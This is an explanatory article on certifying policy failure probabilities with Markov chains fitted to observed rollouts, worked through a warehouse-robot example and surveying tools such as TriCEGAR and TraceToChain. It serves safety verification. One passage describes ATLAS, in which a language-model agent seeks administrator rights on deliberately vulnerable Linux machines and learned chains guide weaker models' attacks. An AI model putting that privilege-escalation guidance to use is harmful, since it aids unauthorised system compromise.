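# What finite-state models built from a policy's observed trajectories can and cannot certify

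## Fitting a Markov chain to a policy's rollouts, and what certifying with it means

A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which a system chooses its next action. Examples include a robot's controller and a language-model agent, which is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. These networks have too many weights for anyone to work out by inspection how often they will fail, but engineers can run them many times and record what happens. A rollout is one recorded run from a start state to an end, and it is complete if nobody cut it off early. An engineer can use a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts to build a Markov chain, a small probabilistic model of the policy's behaviour. A program can then use the chain to compute how likely the policy is to fail.

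A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next that depend only on the current state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses R. A. Howard's example of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the pad it is on determines the probabilities for its next jump. Chains that describe a policy's runs also have states that a run never leaves, one of which represents failure. The failure probability is the probability that a run reaches that state before it ends.

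A probabilistic model checker takes a model of a system and a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds, and computes the probability that the property holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when its first users wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, using tools such as PRISM and Storm. Safety properties tend to be short, and the probability of ever reaching a bad state can be specified in a single line, but building the model is laborious. Traditionally a person writes the model from the system's design, and a trained policy has no such design.

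### A warehouse robot, observed 1,000 times

A robot carries goods across a warehouse where people also walk. Its detailed situation, including camera images, speed and the positions of everyone nearby, takes thousands of numbers to describe. An abstraction is a map that sorts these detailed situations into the chain's few states. Here there are five: Clear, with nobody close; Near, with a person close by; Late, when the robot is braking later than it should; Done; and Collision. Every run ends in Done or Collision. The operator records 1,000 complete rollouts, all starting in Clear, and counts every move from one state to another. These counts form data set A, which contains one collision. Data set B is what the operator might have recorded with slightly better luck, with no collisions.

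| Move | Count in A | Count in B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to Done | 999 | 1,000 |
| Clear to Near | 200 | 200 |
| Near to Clear | 180 | 180 |
| Near to Late | 20 | 20 |
| Late to Clear | 19 | 20 |
| Late to Collision | 1 | 0 |

In A the robot enters Clear 1,199 times (1,000 starts, 180 returns from Near, 19 returns from Late) and leaves it 1,199 times. Checking that entries and exits match is worthwhile in any real data set, because a mismatch would mean that somebody truncated rollouts or lost records.

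Each transition probability in the fitted chain is the count for that move divided by the number of departures from the state where it begins. The robot goes from Clear to Near with probability 200/1,199, about 0.167, and otherwise finishes. From Near, it goes back to Clear with probability 0.9 and on to Late with probability 0.1. From Late, it recovers with probability 0.95 and collides with probability 0.05. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) starts from the same division, estimating that a household agent standing in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on next with probability 31/184, or 16.85%.

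Now for the failure probability. Write $c$, $n$ and $l$ for the probability of eventually colliding from Clear, from Near and from Late. Each of them is an average over the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of moving there, where Done contributes 0 and Collision contributes 1:

$$c = \tfrac{200}{1199}\,n, \qquad n = 0.9\,c + 0.1\,l, \qquad l = 0.95\,c + 0.05.$$

Substituting the last equation into the middle one gives $n = 0.995\,c + 0.005$. Multiplying the equation for $c$ by 1,199 gives $1199\,c = 200\,n$, and substituting for $n$ gives $1199\,c = 199\,c + 1$. So $1000\,c = 1$, and the failure probability from Clear is 0.001. Substituting back gives failure probabilities of about 0.006 from Near and about 0.051 from Late.

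The method also works for larger chains. Katoen (2018) states in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that the probabilities of reaching a state are the unique solution of a system of linear equations. To guarantee uniqueness in general, one first sets the probability to 0 for every state that has no path to the failure state. Textbooks write the same computation with matrices. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving among the states where a run is still going on, and $R$ the probabilities of moving from those states into the final ones. The matrix $N = (I - Q)^{-1}$ then contains the expected number of visits to each state, and $NR$ contains the probabilities of ending in each final state. For the robot, $N$ gives 1.199 expected visits to Clear per run, 0.2 to Near and 0.02 to Late. One visit to Late in twenty ends in a collision, so the collision probability is again 0.02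 × 0.05 = 0.001. It is not a coincidence that this equals the share of rollouts that ended in a collision.

On data set B, the same method estimates the probability of moving from Late to Collision as 0/20. This leaves no path to Collision, so the computed failure probability is exactly zero. The two data sets differ in only one run out of 1,000, so that zero doesn't show that the robot never collides.

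### Three ways to a failure probability

Rollouts are unnecessary if somebody already has a complete model of the environment. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from a Markov decision process, which lists for every state and every available action the probabilities of the next state. Their method begins at the initial state, asks the trained policy which actions it might take there, adds the states to which those actions can lead, and repeats until no new state turns up. It then weights each transition by the policy's own probabilities:

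$$P(s, s') = \sum_a P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. In their small example the action "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, and the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.06. Storm does the rest.

Building the chain exhaustively leaves no sampling error, and it can reveal large errors in analyses that use less computation. On a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker compared their chain with an analysis that follows only the policy's most probable action in each state. That analysis gave a collision probability of 0, while the chain, which includes every action the policy might take, gave 1.

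This approach requires a large model and, more importantly, detailed knowledge of the environment. A grid world with one agent and two moving obstacles already needed 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model. The states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose on the basis of the current state alone. For the warehouse robot, the main difficulty is that somebody would have to write down, with probabilities, how people walk around a warehouse. Any mistake in that description carries over into the result, and no confidence level accounts for it.

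Some systems do supply their own probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds the chain from the output probabilities of a network that generates a sequence piece by piece, then checks it with PRISM. The method prunes improbable branches to keep the chain manageable. It then tightens its upper bound by re-expanding the most probable pruned branches until the probability remaining in pruned branches falls below a target or the method reaches its limit on rounds.

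Statistical model checking uses no chain. It estimates the probability of a property directly from the share of sampled runs that satisfy it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as Monte Carlo simulation at its core: one generates a number of runs, scores each as 1 or 0, and puts a confidence interval around the average. This requires a way to recognise a collision, but no definition of Near or Late. The method also needs very little memory, whereas the memory needed to learn a chain grows with the square of the number of states.

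The possible guarantees depend on how the analyst gets the runs. The classical form of the method simulates a system on demand, from any state the analyst chooses. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, studied deployed systems that an analyst can observe but not control. With a fixed set of recorded runs, they could not promise an error rate in advance, so their algorithm reports how strong the evidence is and may answer "don't know". An operator with 1,000 logged rollouts and no way to collect more is in the same position.

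Deep statistical model checking, described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), is a mixed form in which the trained network picks the actions and a formal model of the task generates their consequences. The network can be a black box, but the task must be modeled by hand, so errors in that model affect sampled results just as they affect exhaustive ones.

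Fitting a Markov chain to rollouts is a middle ground between the exhaustive method and plain sampling. It needs no model of the environment and can use the same recordings as statistical model checking. It produces an explicit model, which an analyst can use to answer further questions without running the policy again. Unlike counting failures, however, it requires the chain's few states to capture what matters for the future of a run.

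### Where the practice comes from

The idea of learning a Markov chain for verification is about two decades old. *Learning Continuous Time Markov Chains from Sample Executions* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) gives an algorithm for learning chains with random waiting times between moves, which its creators intended partly for black-box verification. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) pursued the same goal for embedded software in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*. They argued that accurate models of industrial systems are slow and hard to build, and that old or bought-in components rarely have documentation.

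Their algorithm builds its states from the data, whereas a person chose the warehouse operator's states. It starts with a tree that has a node for every observed beginning of a run, with counts of what came next. It then merges two nodes whenever their recorded continuations agree within a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate, and the merged nodes become the states of the chain. Mao and colleagues proved that, if a Markov chain of a suitable kind generated the data, the learned chain gives the right probability for every property in a standard temporal logic as the number of runs goes to infinity. The theorem does not bound the error of a chain learned from an operator's 1,000 rollouts.

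Since 2025 researchers have applied the approach to language-model agents. Wang and Wei developed a monitor that warns when the predicted probability of staying safe drops too low, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a pipeline that fits a chain to agents' execution traces. The wider field is young. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. Runtime monitoring was the most mature strategy, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

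### What a certificate has to state

A model checker applied to data set A returns 0.001, to as many decimal places as anyone wants. The precision belongs to the arithmetic. Storm or PRISM verifies the fitted chain, and the fitted chain is an estimate, so the output by itself certifies nothing about the robot. A certificate is a stated bound on a failure probability, with its confidence level and the assumptions under which it holds. Here is one that data set A supports:

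> With 95% confidence, a run that starts in Clear ends in Collision with probability at most 0.0048, provided the 1,000 rollouts were independent and future runs take place under the same conditions.

The figure of 0.0048 is the upper limit of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses only the count of collisions. If the true failure probability were that high, the chance of seeing one collision or none in 1,000 runs would be less than 5%. The limit is nearly five times the chain's estimate because a single observed collision leaves that much uncertainty about the true probability.

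This certificate covers only the probability of a collision in a run, which is narrower than "the robot is safe" because it leaves out near misses, dropped loads and blocked fire exits. This probability also differs from a rate per hour of operation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that safety analysts usually choose a continuous-time Markov chain when they want a rate over a period. It is easy to forget to convert between the two. At 0.001 collisions per run, a robot that makes 200 runs a day would collide about once every five working days.

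People misread confidence more than any other part. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this robot is safe. If many operators each collected 1,000 rollouts and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound that holds. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checking tools use approximations that err more often than their stated confidence allows, and that the textbook interval falls well short of its stated confidence for some true probabilities. They call a method sound only if it reaches the stated confidence whatever the true probability is, and the Clopper–Pearson interval meets this requirement.

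Every rollout in the example began in Clear, but the certificate still has to state the start distribution. Suppose that after a layout change, one run in ten begins with a person already close by. The failure probability on the fitted chain then rises from 0.001 to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.006, or about 0.0015. This is an increase of about 50%, even though the policy and the transition probabilities have not changed.

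The assumptions behind the bound depend on how the operator computed it. A bound from counting assumes that the rollouts are independent and that conditions don't change. If the 1,000 rollouts came from ten mornings with the same three people on the floor, they contain less information than 1,000 independent rollouts would. A bound computed from a fitted chain also assumes that the probability of a collision from Late is the same whether a person stepped out from behind a shelf or had been walking towards the robot for some time. If the probabilities differ, the estimate of 0.05 is an average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurred in the rollouts.

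## Choosing the states and testing whether the chain fits

A person chose the five states of the warehouse chain and decided how late braking must be to count as Late. Every probability in the fitted chain depends on that decision. If the choice is poor, more rollouts only give more precise estimates of the wrong averages.

### Why merging situations breaks the Markov property

Suppose ten of the 20 late brakings in data set A happened with a loaded robot and ten with an unloaded one. Loaded robots take longer to stop and collide in 10% of their late brakings, while unloaded robots collide in none. The chain has a single state for both, so it gives both a collision probability of 5%, half the loaded robots' actual risk. If the warehouse started sending out only loaded robots and nothing else changed, the failure probability of a run would rise from 0.001 to about 0.002, but the fitted chain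 would still give 0.001.

The probability of the next move can also depend on the robot's history. Suppose each robot keeps its load for a whole run, and half of the robots that brake late for the first time are loaded. Only loaded robots collide, and they do so 10% of the times they brake late, so the collision probability the first time is 5%. Among the robots that recover, the loaded share is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If one of these robots brakes late again in the same run, its collision probability is therefore about 4.7%. The robot is in Late both times, but the probabilities differ, which the definition of a Markov chain rules out.

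Kemeny and Snell worked out exactly when merging is harmless, in a theorem that *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. Take a Markov chain on the detailed situations and sort these into groups. The groups form a Markov chain, whatever the start, if and only if all situations within a group have the same probability of moving into each group. In symbols, for every pair of groups $G$ and $H$,

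$$\sum_{y \in H} P(x, y) = \sum_{y \in H} P(x', y) \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in G.$$

Mathematicians call a chain lumpable if it meets this condition. The warehouse chain doesn't, because "late and loaded" leads to Collision with probability 0.1 and "late and unloaded" with probability 0. Merging states typically disrupts the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024). *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) adds that failing the condition guarantees non-Markov behaviour only for some start distributions, which may not include the one an operator uses.

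The obvious fix is to split Late in two, but each new state would have only 10 recorded departures instead of 20, so its estimated probabilities would be less certain. An analyst who keeps splitting until every group is uniform may end up with nearly as many states as rollouts and very few departures from each. The right split also depends on the question. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* points out that one grouping of a system's states can be Markov while another is not, so the same log might support a good chain for questions about blocked aisles but a bad one for questions about collisions.

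### Getting states from rules, clusters and language models

The most direct method is for an expert to write predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the detailed situation, and make each combination of their values a state. "A person is within two metres" could be the predicate behind Near. An expert who knows that loads lengthen braking distances can include the load in the states before anybody has been hurt. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback of this method for AgentGuard, an earlier monitor for language-model agents in which developers define the states by hand. The rules take a lot of work to write, they are sensitive to changes in a tool's interface or the format of the agent's memory, and somebody has to update them whenever the agent changes.

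TriCEGAR learns the predicates from logs instead. At every tool call it records variables that a developer has selected, such as a step counter, the number of files written or whether the tests passed. It then grows a decision tree out of simple questions about these variables: whether a number exceeds a threshold, whether a flag is true, whether a list is empty. At each node the algorithm picks the question $q$ with the highest information gain about which tool the agent calls next,

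$$\mathrm{IG}(S, q) = H(S) - \frac{|S_{\text{yes}}|}{|S|}\,H(S_{\text{yes}}) - \frac{|S_{\text{no}}|}{|S|}\,H(S_{\text{no}}).$$

Here $S$ is the set of recorded situations at the node, and $H$ is the entropy of the agent's next tool call, which is zero if the agent always calls the same tool. The leaves of the finished tree become the states.

This criterion separates situations in which the agent acts differently, which may not be the difference that matters for safety. Loaded and unloaded robots both brake, so splitting on load would have a gain of zero and the tree would never include that split. In an appendix, Koohestani and colleagues mention labeling each situation by whether the run later violates the safety property instead. With those labels, splitting the 20 late brakings by load would reduce the entropy from 0.29 to 0.23 bits. This gain is small and could still fall below the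 minimum the algorithm uses to avoid overfitting.

The "CEGAR" in the name stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. If the model checker finds that the chain violates a property, the method compares the offending path with the log. The path may join the beginning of one run to the end of another that passed through the same state, even though no recorded run made those moves in succession. Such a path suggests that the state merges situations that behave differently, so the method splits the state with a further question and rebuilds the model. Koohestani and colleagues have designed this loop but left its probabilistic version for later. Their working prototype learns the first tree but does not refine it.

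They tested the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces from randomised operations and 1,000 traces with injected anomalies. It detected runs with an unusual length or ratio of reads to writes, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio, which they attribute to states that are too general. The prototype builds a Markov decision process that leaves the choice of tool open, and uses Storm to compute the lowest failure probability over all ways of choosing. This gives the risk under the best possible choices, but a safety certificate would need the highest failure probability.

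TraceToChain, the pipeline presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, defines states by clustering instead of predicates. It turns each step of an agent's run into a list of numbers, either by rule (the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, the error code) or with a neural network that encodes the agent's written reasoning. Ward's method then starts with every step as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least to the spread within clusters. The pipeline chooses the number of clusters that maximises the silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own cluster and far from the next one. This procedure groups steps with similar features, but lumpability requires steps in the same cluster to have the same probabilities of moving to each cluster, and these probabilities can differ greatly even between steps with identical error codes.

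State merging compares futures directly. AAlergia is the algorithm with which Mao and colleagues merge nodes in a tree of recorded runs. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of runs that passed through two nodes of the tree, and $P_1(s)$ and $P_2(s)$ the shares of those runs that continued with the sequence $s$. The algorithm merges the nodes if their last observation is the same and if, for every continuation $s$,

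$$|P_1(s) - P_2(s)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\alpha \ln n_1}{n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\alpha \ln n_2}{n_2}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how readily nodes merge, and the proof that the algorithm eventually finds the right structure assumes $\alpha > 1$. Because each node has its own history, the algorithm can assign different states to situations that look the same at the moment. If the log recorded that a robot had picked up a load earlier in the run, AAlergia could in principle separate the two kinds of late braking.

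In practice the algorithm would need a very large log. With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever both nodes have between 2 and 113 visits. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the algorithm merges any two such nodes with the same last observation, whatever happened next. To distinguish a collision probability of 10% from one of zero, it needs about 24,000 late brakings of each kind. The warehouse records ten of each per 1,000 rollouts, so this would take about 2.4 million rollouts. Mao and colleagues make a similar criticism of an older version of the algorithm, whose test never rejects when a node has too little data.

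A smaller $\alpha$ makes the test stricter, but the proof no longer applies. Mao and colleagues choose $\alpha$ for each data set by maximising the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rises with the model's fit to the data and falls with its number of states. Their search works properly only if the score has a single peak. Wang, Sun and colleagues (*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, 2016) plotted the score for several benchmark systems and found that it can fluctuate as $\alpha$ changes. They replaced the search with a genetic algorithm that generates new candidate chains from existing ones and keeps those with the best scores.

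Merging unlike situations sometimes adds little error. Mao and colleagues tested this on the dice game craps, in which a player who doesn't win or lose on the first roll must repeat that roll, called the point, before rolling a seven. The chance of repeating it on any given roll is 1/12 for a four, 1/9 for a five and 5/36 for a six. When they hid the value of the point from the algorithm, it learned a chain with four states, while the real game has nine. The chain was learned from 4,251 games, and its probabilities for about 1,100 randomly generated properties differed from the true ones by 0.005 on average. The merged situations differ by only a few percentage points per roll, and the events being predicted are common. Collisions are rare, and their probability can differ much more between merged situations.

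The newest way to get states is to have a language model name them. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) applied this to HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that starts as an ordinary user of a Linux machine and tries to gain administrator rights. They recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model. For each machine, the same model then read all the runs, proposed categories for the commands and the machine's replies, merged categories with the same meaning, and assigned every step a command category and a reply category. They then used Alergia, the family of state-merging algorithms that includes AAlergia, to turn these sequences into a Markov chain.

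The chains are readable, and some of the behavior they show is surprising. On one machine, any user could run any command as administrator, but just after discovering this, the agent exploited it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The chains also helped guide weaker models. When a program followed the learned chain during an attack and suggested one step at a time, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, up from 1, and a model with 8 billion succeeded in 17, up from 3. However, giving the smaller model a list of the chain's most common successful steps lowered its score to 1 in 60.

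However, a chain can be a good guide even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no test of fit and leave model checking to future work. One of their chains has 57 states learned from at most 400 steps, an average of at most about seven steps per state. With so few visits, a merging test has little power to tell states apart, so most of the 57 probably reflect the language model's categories. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, might have produced different ones.

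### The order test and the first-passage test

TraceToChain is the only one of these pipelines with a built-in test that can reject the finished chain. After clustering, it counts the transitions, adds one to each count so that unseen transitions don't get probability zero, and then runs two tests.

The order test compares the fitted chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states and not only on the current one. A second-order chain always fits the data at least as well, because it has more probabilities to adjust, so the comparison needs a penalty. TraceToChain uses the Akaike information criterion:

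$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of the probability that each chain gives to the observed runs, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of free probabilities. A positive result favours the first-order chain. The warehouse chain has three states in which a run is still going on and two final ones, so each row has four free probabilities. That makes 12 for the first-order chain and 36 for the second-order chain, which has a row for every pair of states. To win, the second-order chain has to raise the log-probability of the data by more than 24.

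The first-passage test checks whether the fitted chain correctly predicts the distribution of the number of steps successful runs take. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions, and in TraceToChain the chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05. The pipeline requires a chain to pass both tests. If it fails either, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises drawing no conclusions about reliability until somebody has divided up the data, changed the features or moved to a richer model. For chains that pass, the pipeline computes 95% intervals for each transition probability by two methods, a Dirichlet posterior and a bootstrap over whole runs. Their median widths are around 0.1, and they take the states as given, so they don't cover errors in the abstraction.

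Simulations show why one test isn't enough. The combined rule accepted all 30 sets of 300 runs from a known first-order chain. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the first-passage test rejected none and the order test rejected all, with $\Delta_{\text{AIC}}$ between −1,540 and −1,310. Chains with quite different step-by-step behaviour can take equally long to succeed, and a test that compares only total durations misses the difference. The dependence in these simulations was strong (the second-order component had a weight of 0.6), so the results are little evidence of how the order test handles weak dependence.

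In the main validation, TraceToChain's developers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks from a known chain with a structure modelled on MAST, a public collection of failures in multi-agent systems. They added noise to the features and cut about 5% of the runs short. For each framework, the pipeline built its states and chain from 200 runs, and the developers compared its predictions with the 200 held-out runs. At every horizon up to 50 steps, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by then was within 0.053 of the observed share, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest gaps was 0.048. All seven chains passed the first-passage test, with p-values of 0.78 or more.

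So the pipeline can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but these synthetic data can't settle whether real agents' runs look like a Markov chain. The MAST release lacks the step-by-step features that the pipeline needs, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves the analysis of raw runs from SWE-bench (repairing software) and tau-bench (serving customers with tools) for later.

An error of 0.05 is tolerable for a success rate. If the chain predicts that an agent finishes 70% of its tasks, the true figure is probably between 65% and 75%. Some of the discrepancy is also noise, since a success rate near one half measured over 200 test runs has a standard error of 0.035. But for a failure rate of one in a thousand, an error of 0.05 is 50 times the rate itself. A chain that predicted no failures would be off by only 0.001 and would count as an excellent fit, and 200 test runs would contain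 only 0.2 failures on average.

### Errors that a passed test leaves in place

The first-passage test can barely detect errors in the collision probabilities, because it uses only successful runs. Suppose the true probability of a collision from Late were 10% and the fitted chain had 5%. The correct chain would lose one more run in 1,000 to collisions, which would shift the distribution of success times by about 0.001 at most. With 999 successful runs, the test rejects only if the gap between the distributions exceeds roughly 0.04. The held-out validation had at most 200 successful runs per framework, so gaps below about 0.1 would have passed. The high p-values are also a sign of a lenient test, because step counts are whole numbers with many ties, and the standard p-values are too large for such data.

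The order test has trouble with rarely visited states. Suppose the state before Late revealed whether the robot was loaded. A second-order chain could then split the 20 late brakings into ten with one collision and ten with none, which would raise the log-probability of the data by 0.72. The criterion subtracts 1 for every additional free probability, so it would keep the merged state even if the second-order chain needed only one more. For this difference alone to offset the penalty for all 24 additional probabilities, the data would have to include about 670 late brakings, which would take more than 33,000 rollouts. A better test would not help with data set A, because it contains only one collision, and if loads made no difference, that collision would still have happened to a loaded robot half the time.

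In the actual warehouse chain, the second-order model has no such information to use. The robot enters Late only from Near, so the last two states are always Near and Late, and the second-order row for Late is identical to the first-order one. The longer history does carry some information about the load, and a robot that has already recovered from one late braking has a slightly lower risk. But the shortest way back to Late is through Clear and Near, so only a chain of order four or more would take the earlier braking into account, and it would have to distinguish a risk of 4.7% from one of 5%.

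Comparing higher orders is of limited help. A merged process is rarely a Markov chain of any fixed order, according to *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016), and each additional step of memory multiplies the number of rows to estimate. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch when they learned a chain for a protocol by which computers elect a leader. The true probability of having a leader within a given number of rounds rises in jumps as the number of rounds grows, but the learned chain gave a smooth curve that was far off at three, four and five rounds.

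Instead of testing whether the abstraction is exact, one can measure how wrong it is and bound the consequences. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, discounted so that later success counts for less. Their bound on the gap between the real system and the abstract model is

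$$\frac{L}{\xi\,(1 - \gamma)},$$

where $L$ is the average distance between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next abstract state, $1/\xi$ is the average length of a run and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound requires an abstraction that never confuses a bad state with a harmless one, but it doesn't require the merged process to be Markov.

In the warehouse model, the only error is in Late, where the modelled probabilities are off by 0.05 for loaded and unloaded robots alike. A run visits Late 0.02 times on average, so $L/\xi$ is 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the gap is 0.1, a hundred times the failure probability. The operator also doesn't know $L$ and has to estimate it from the rollouts. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it as one minus the average probability that the model assigned to the state that came next. This estimate doesn't fall below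 the true value except by sampling error, but it is large whenever the system is random. For a fair coin with a perfect model, the true distance is 0 and the estimate is 0.5.

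## What the fitted chain adds to counting failures

A bad choice of states can distort most of the probabilities computed from a fitted chain, but not the overall failure probability. If the rollouts are complete and the counts are unadjusted, the chain's failure probability from the observed start distribution equals the share of rollouts that failed, so counting failures gives the same number without the chain.

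### Why the chain returns the observed failure rate

The proof only requires keeping track of visits. Let $m$ be the number of rollouts, $s_i$ the number that start in state $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number of recorded moves from $i$ to $j$, and $n_i$ the number of departures from $i$. Since no rollout stops midway, the robot leaves each non-final state as often as it enters it:

$$n_i = s_i + \sum_k n_{ki},$$

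where the sum runs over the non-final states. The fitted probability of moving from $k$ to $i$ is $\hat p_{ki} = n_{ki}/n_k$. Substituting $n_k \hat p_{ki}$ for $n_{ki}$ and dividing by $m$ gives

$$\frac{n_i}{m} = \frac{s_i}{m} + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}\,\hat p_{ki}.$$

These are the equations for the expected number of visits to each state in the fitted chain: the probability of starting there plus the expected arrivals from elsewhere. They have only one solution, because every state in the log has a recorded path to an end. So the chain's expected visits are the observed average visits, $n_i/m$. To get the failure probability, multiply the visits to each state by the fitted probability of moving from there to the failure state $F$, and add up:

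$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{m} \cdot \frac{n_{iF}}{n_i} = \frac{\sum_i n_{iF}}{m}.$$

A failed rollout enters $F$ exactly once, so the right-hand side is the share of rollouts that failed.

For data set A, the sum is 20/1,000 × 1/20. The 20 cancels, which leaves 1/1,000.

The proof doesn't use the Markov property, so it holds even though loaded and unloaded robots share the state Late, and it would hold under any other dependence on history. An operator could even merge Clear, Near and Late into a single state, Running. Of the 1,419 moves in data set A, 419 would then lead from Running back to itself, 999 to Done and one to Collision. The failure probability would still be 1/(999 + 1), or 0.001. Agreement with the observed failure rate is therefore no evidence that a chain fits.

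An unadjusted chain predicts failures only if the log contains at least one, so its estimate for data set B was zero. On data set A, the chain's estimate is exactly as uncertain as the count, so the upper limit stays at 0.0048.

A cleverer use of the intermediate states cannot give a more precise estimate that is also unbiased (right on average), as Grünewälder and Obermayer (2010) showed in *The optimal unbiased value estimator*. They studied estimates of the expected future reward from a state in reinforcement learning, and a reward of 1 for entering Collision makes this a failure probability. If every relevant run passes through the state and later rewards count in full, the fitted chain gives the plain average over runs, a result they credit to a 1996 theorem by Singh and Sutton. They proved that in this case the plain average has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators, even when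 the data come from a Markov chain. Every warehouse rollout starts in Clear, so every run passes through that state as the result requires.

Both conditions on the data matter. A truncated rollout enters its last state without leaving it, so the first equation fails. Smoothing breaks the second step. Adding one to every count, as TraceToChain does, raises the failure probability on data set A from 0.001 to about 0.0038 without any new observations.

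### The risk from an intermediate state

A runtime monitor must estimate how likely a collision is once a person is close by, a state called Near. To estimate this by counting, the operator calculates what share of the rollouts that reached Near later ended in a collision. The fitted chain can also use rollouts that never passed through Near, provided they visited some of the states that follow it.

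*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows that how much the fitted chain improves on counting depends on how the runs overlap. With finitely many states and a fixed batch of data, temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, solves the same equations as the fitted chain. In the paper's introductory example, a shop tests 100 designs of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Counting estimates each design's sales rate from its own visitors alone. The chain multiplies each design's click rate by a purchase rate at checkout estimated from the visitors to all 100 designs. If few visitors click and few of those buy, the chain's estimate is much more precise.

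Their theorem gives the exact gain for large data sets. As the number of runs grows, the mean squared error of the chain's estimate from state $s$, divided by that of counting, approaches

$$\sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s \to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]}.$$

Here $N(s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$ in a run, and $N(s \to s')$ is the number of those visits that come after the run has reached $s$. The weights $\mu_s$ add up to 1 and are largest for states that runs from $s$ visit often and where the next move strongly affects the outcome. In a simulation with 2,000 runs through 120 layers of five states, the chain's error was about a fifth of the error from counting failures.

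In the warehouse, a robot can only reach Late through Near, so counting already uses every late braking. The ratio for Near is 0.999, and the chain reduces the mean squared error by less than 0.1%. If the operator instead split Near into ten states, one for each aisle, and kept a single Late state, each aisle would have about 20 encounters and two late brakings. Counting would give a risk of around 5% for the aisle where the collision happened and zero for the other nine, while the chain would give about 0.6% for all ten. If the aisles really are alike, the ratio would then be about 0.15, so the chain's mean squared error would be about 85% smaller than counting's.

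This gain depends on the Markov property. If one aisle has a blind corner, late braking there is more dangerous, and the pooled estimate is too low for that aisle and too high for the others. More data won't correct these errors. The operator could give each aisle its own Late state, but then far fewer runs would share states and most of the gain would disappear. Cheikhi and Russo point out that in the web shop, the two methods agree again if the state records which design the visitor saw.

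Even when the true process is a Markov chain, the fitted chain's estimate from an intermediate state can be slightly biased if runs can return to earlier states, as they do in the warehouse. Grünewälder and Obermayer proved that this bias shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

A similar distinction between whole runs and intermediate states arises when medical statisticians follow patients between stages of a disease. They use the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which resembles a fitted chain whose transition probabilities can change over time. If patients leave a study at random, the estimator converges to the correct probability of being in each stage at a given time, even without the Markov property. According to *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (2025), however, the probability of moving on from a given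 stage requires other estimators when the process isn't Markov.

### Longer horizons, design changes and new questions

The identity applies to whether a run fails, but not to when it fails. The earliest possible collision in the warehouse is on the third move, through Near and Late. The chain fitted to data set A gives a probability of 0.167 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0008, that a run collides that early. The observed share is 0.001 if the one collision happened on the third move, and zero if it happened later.

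For any number of moves $d$, the probability of failing within $d$ moves is

$$\bar s\,(I - Q^d)\,N r,$$

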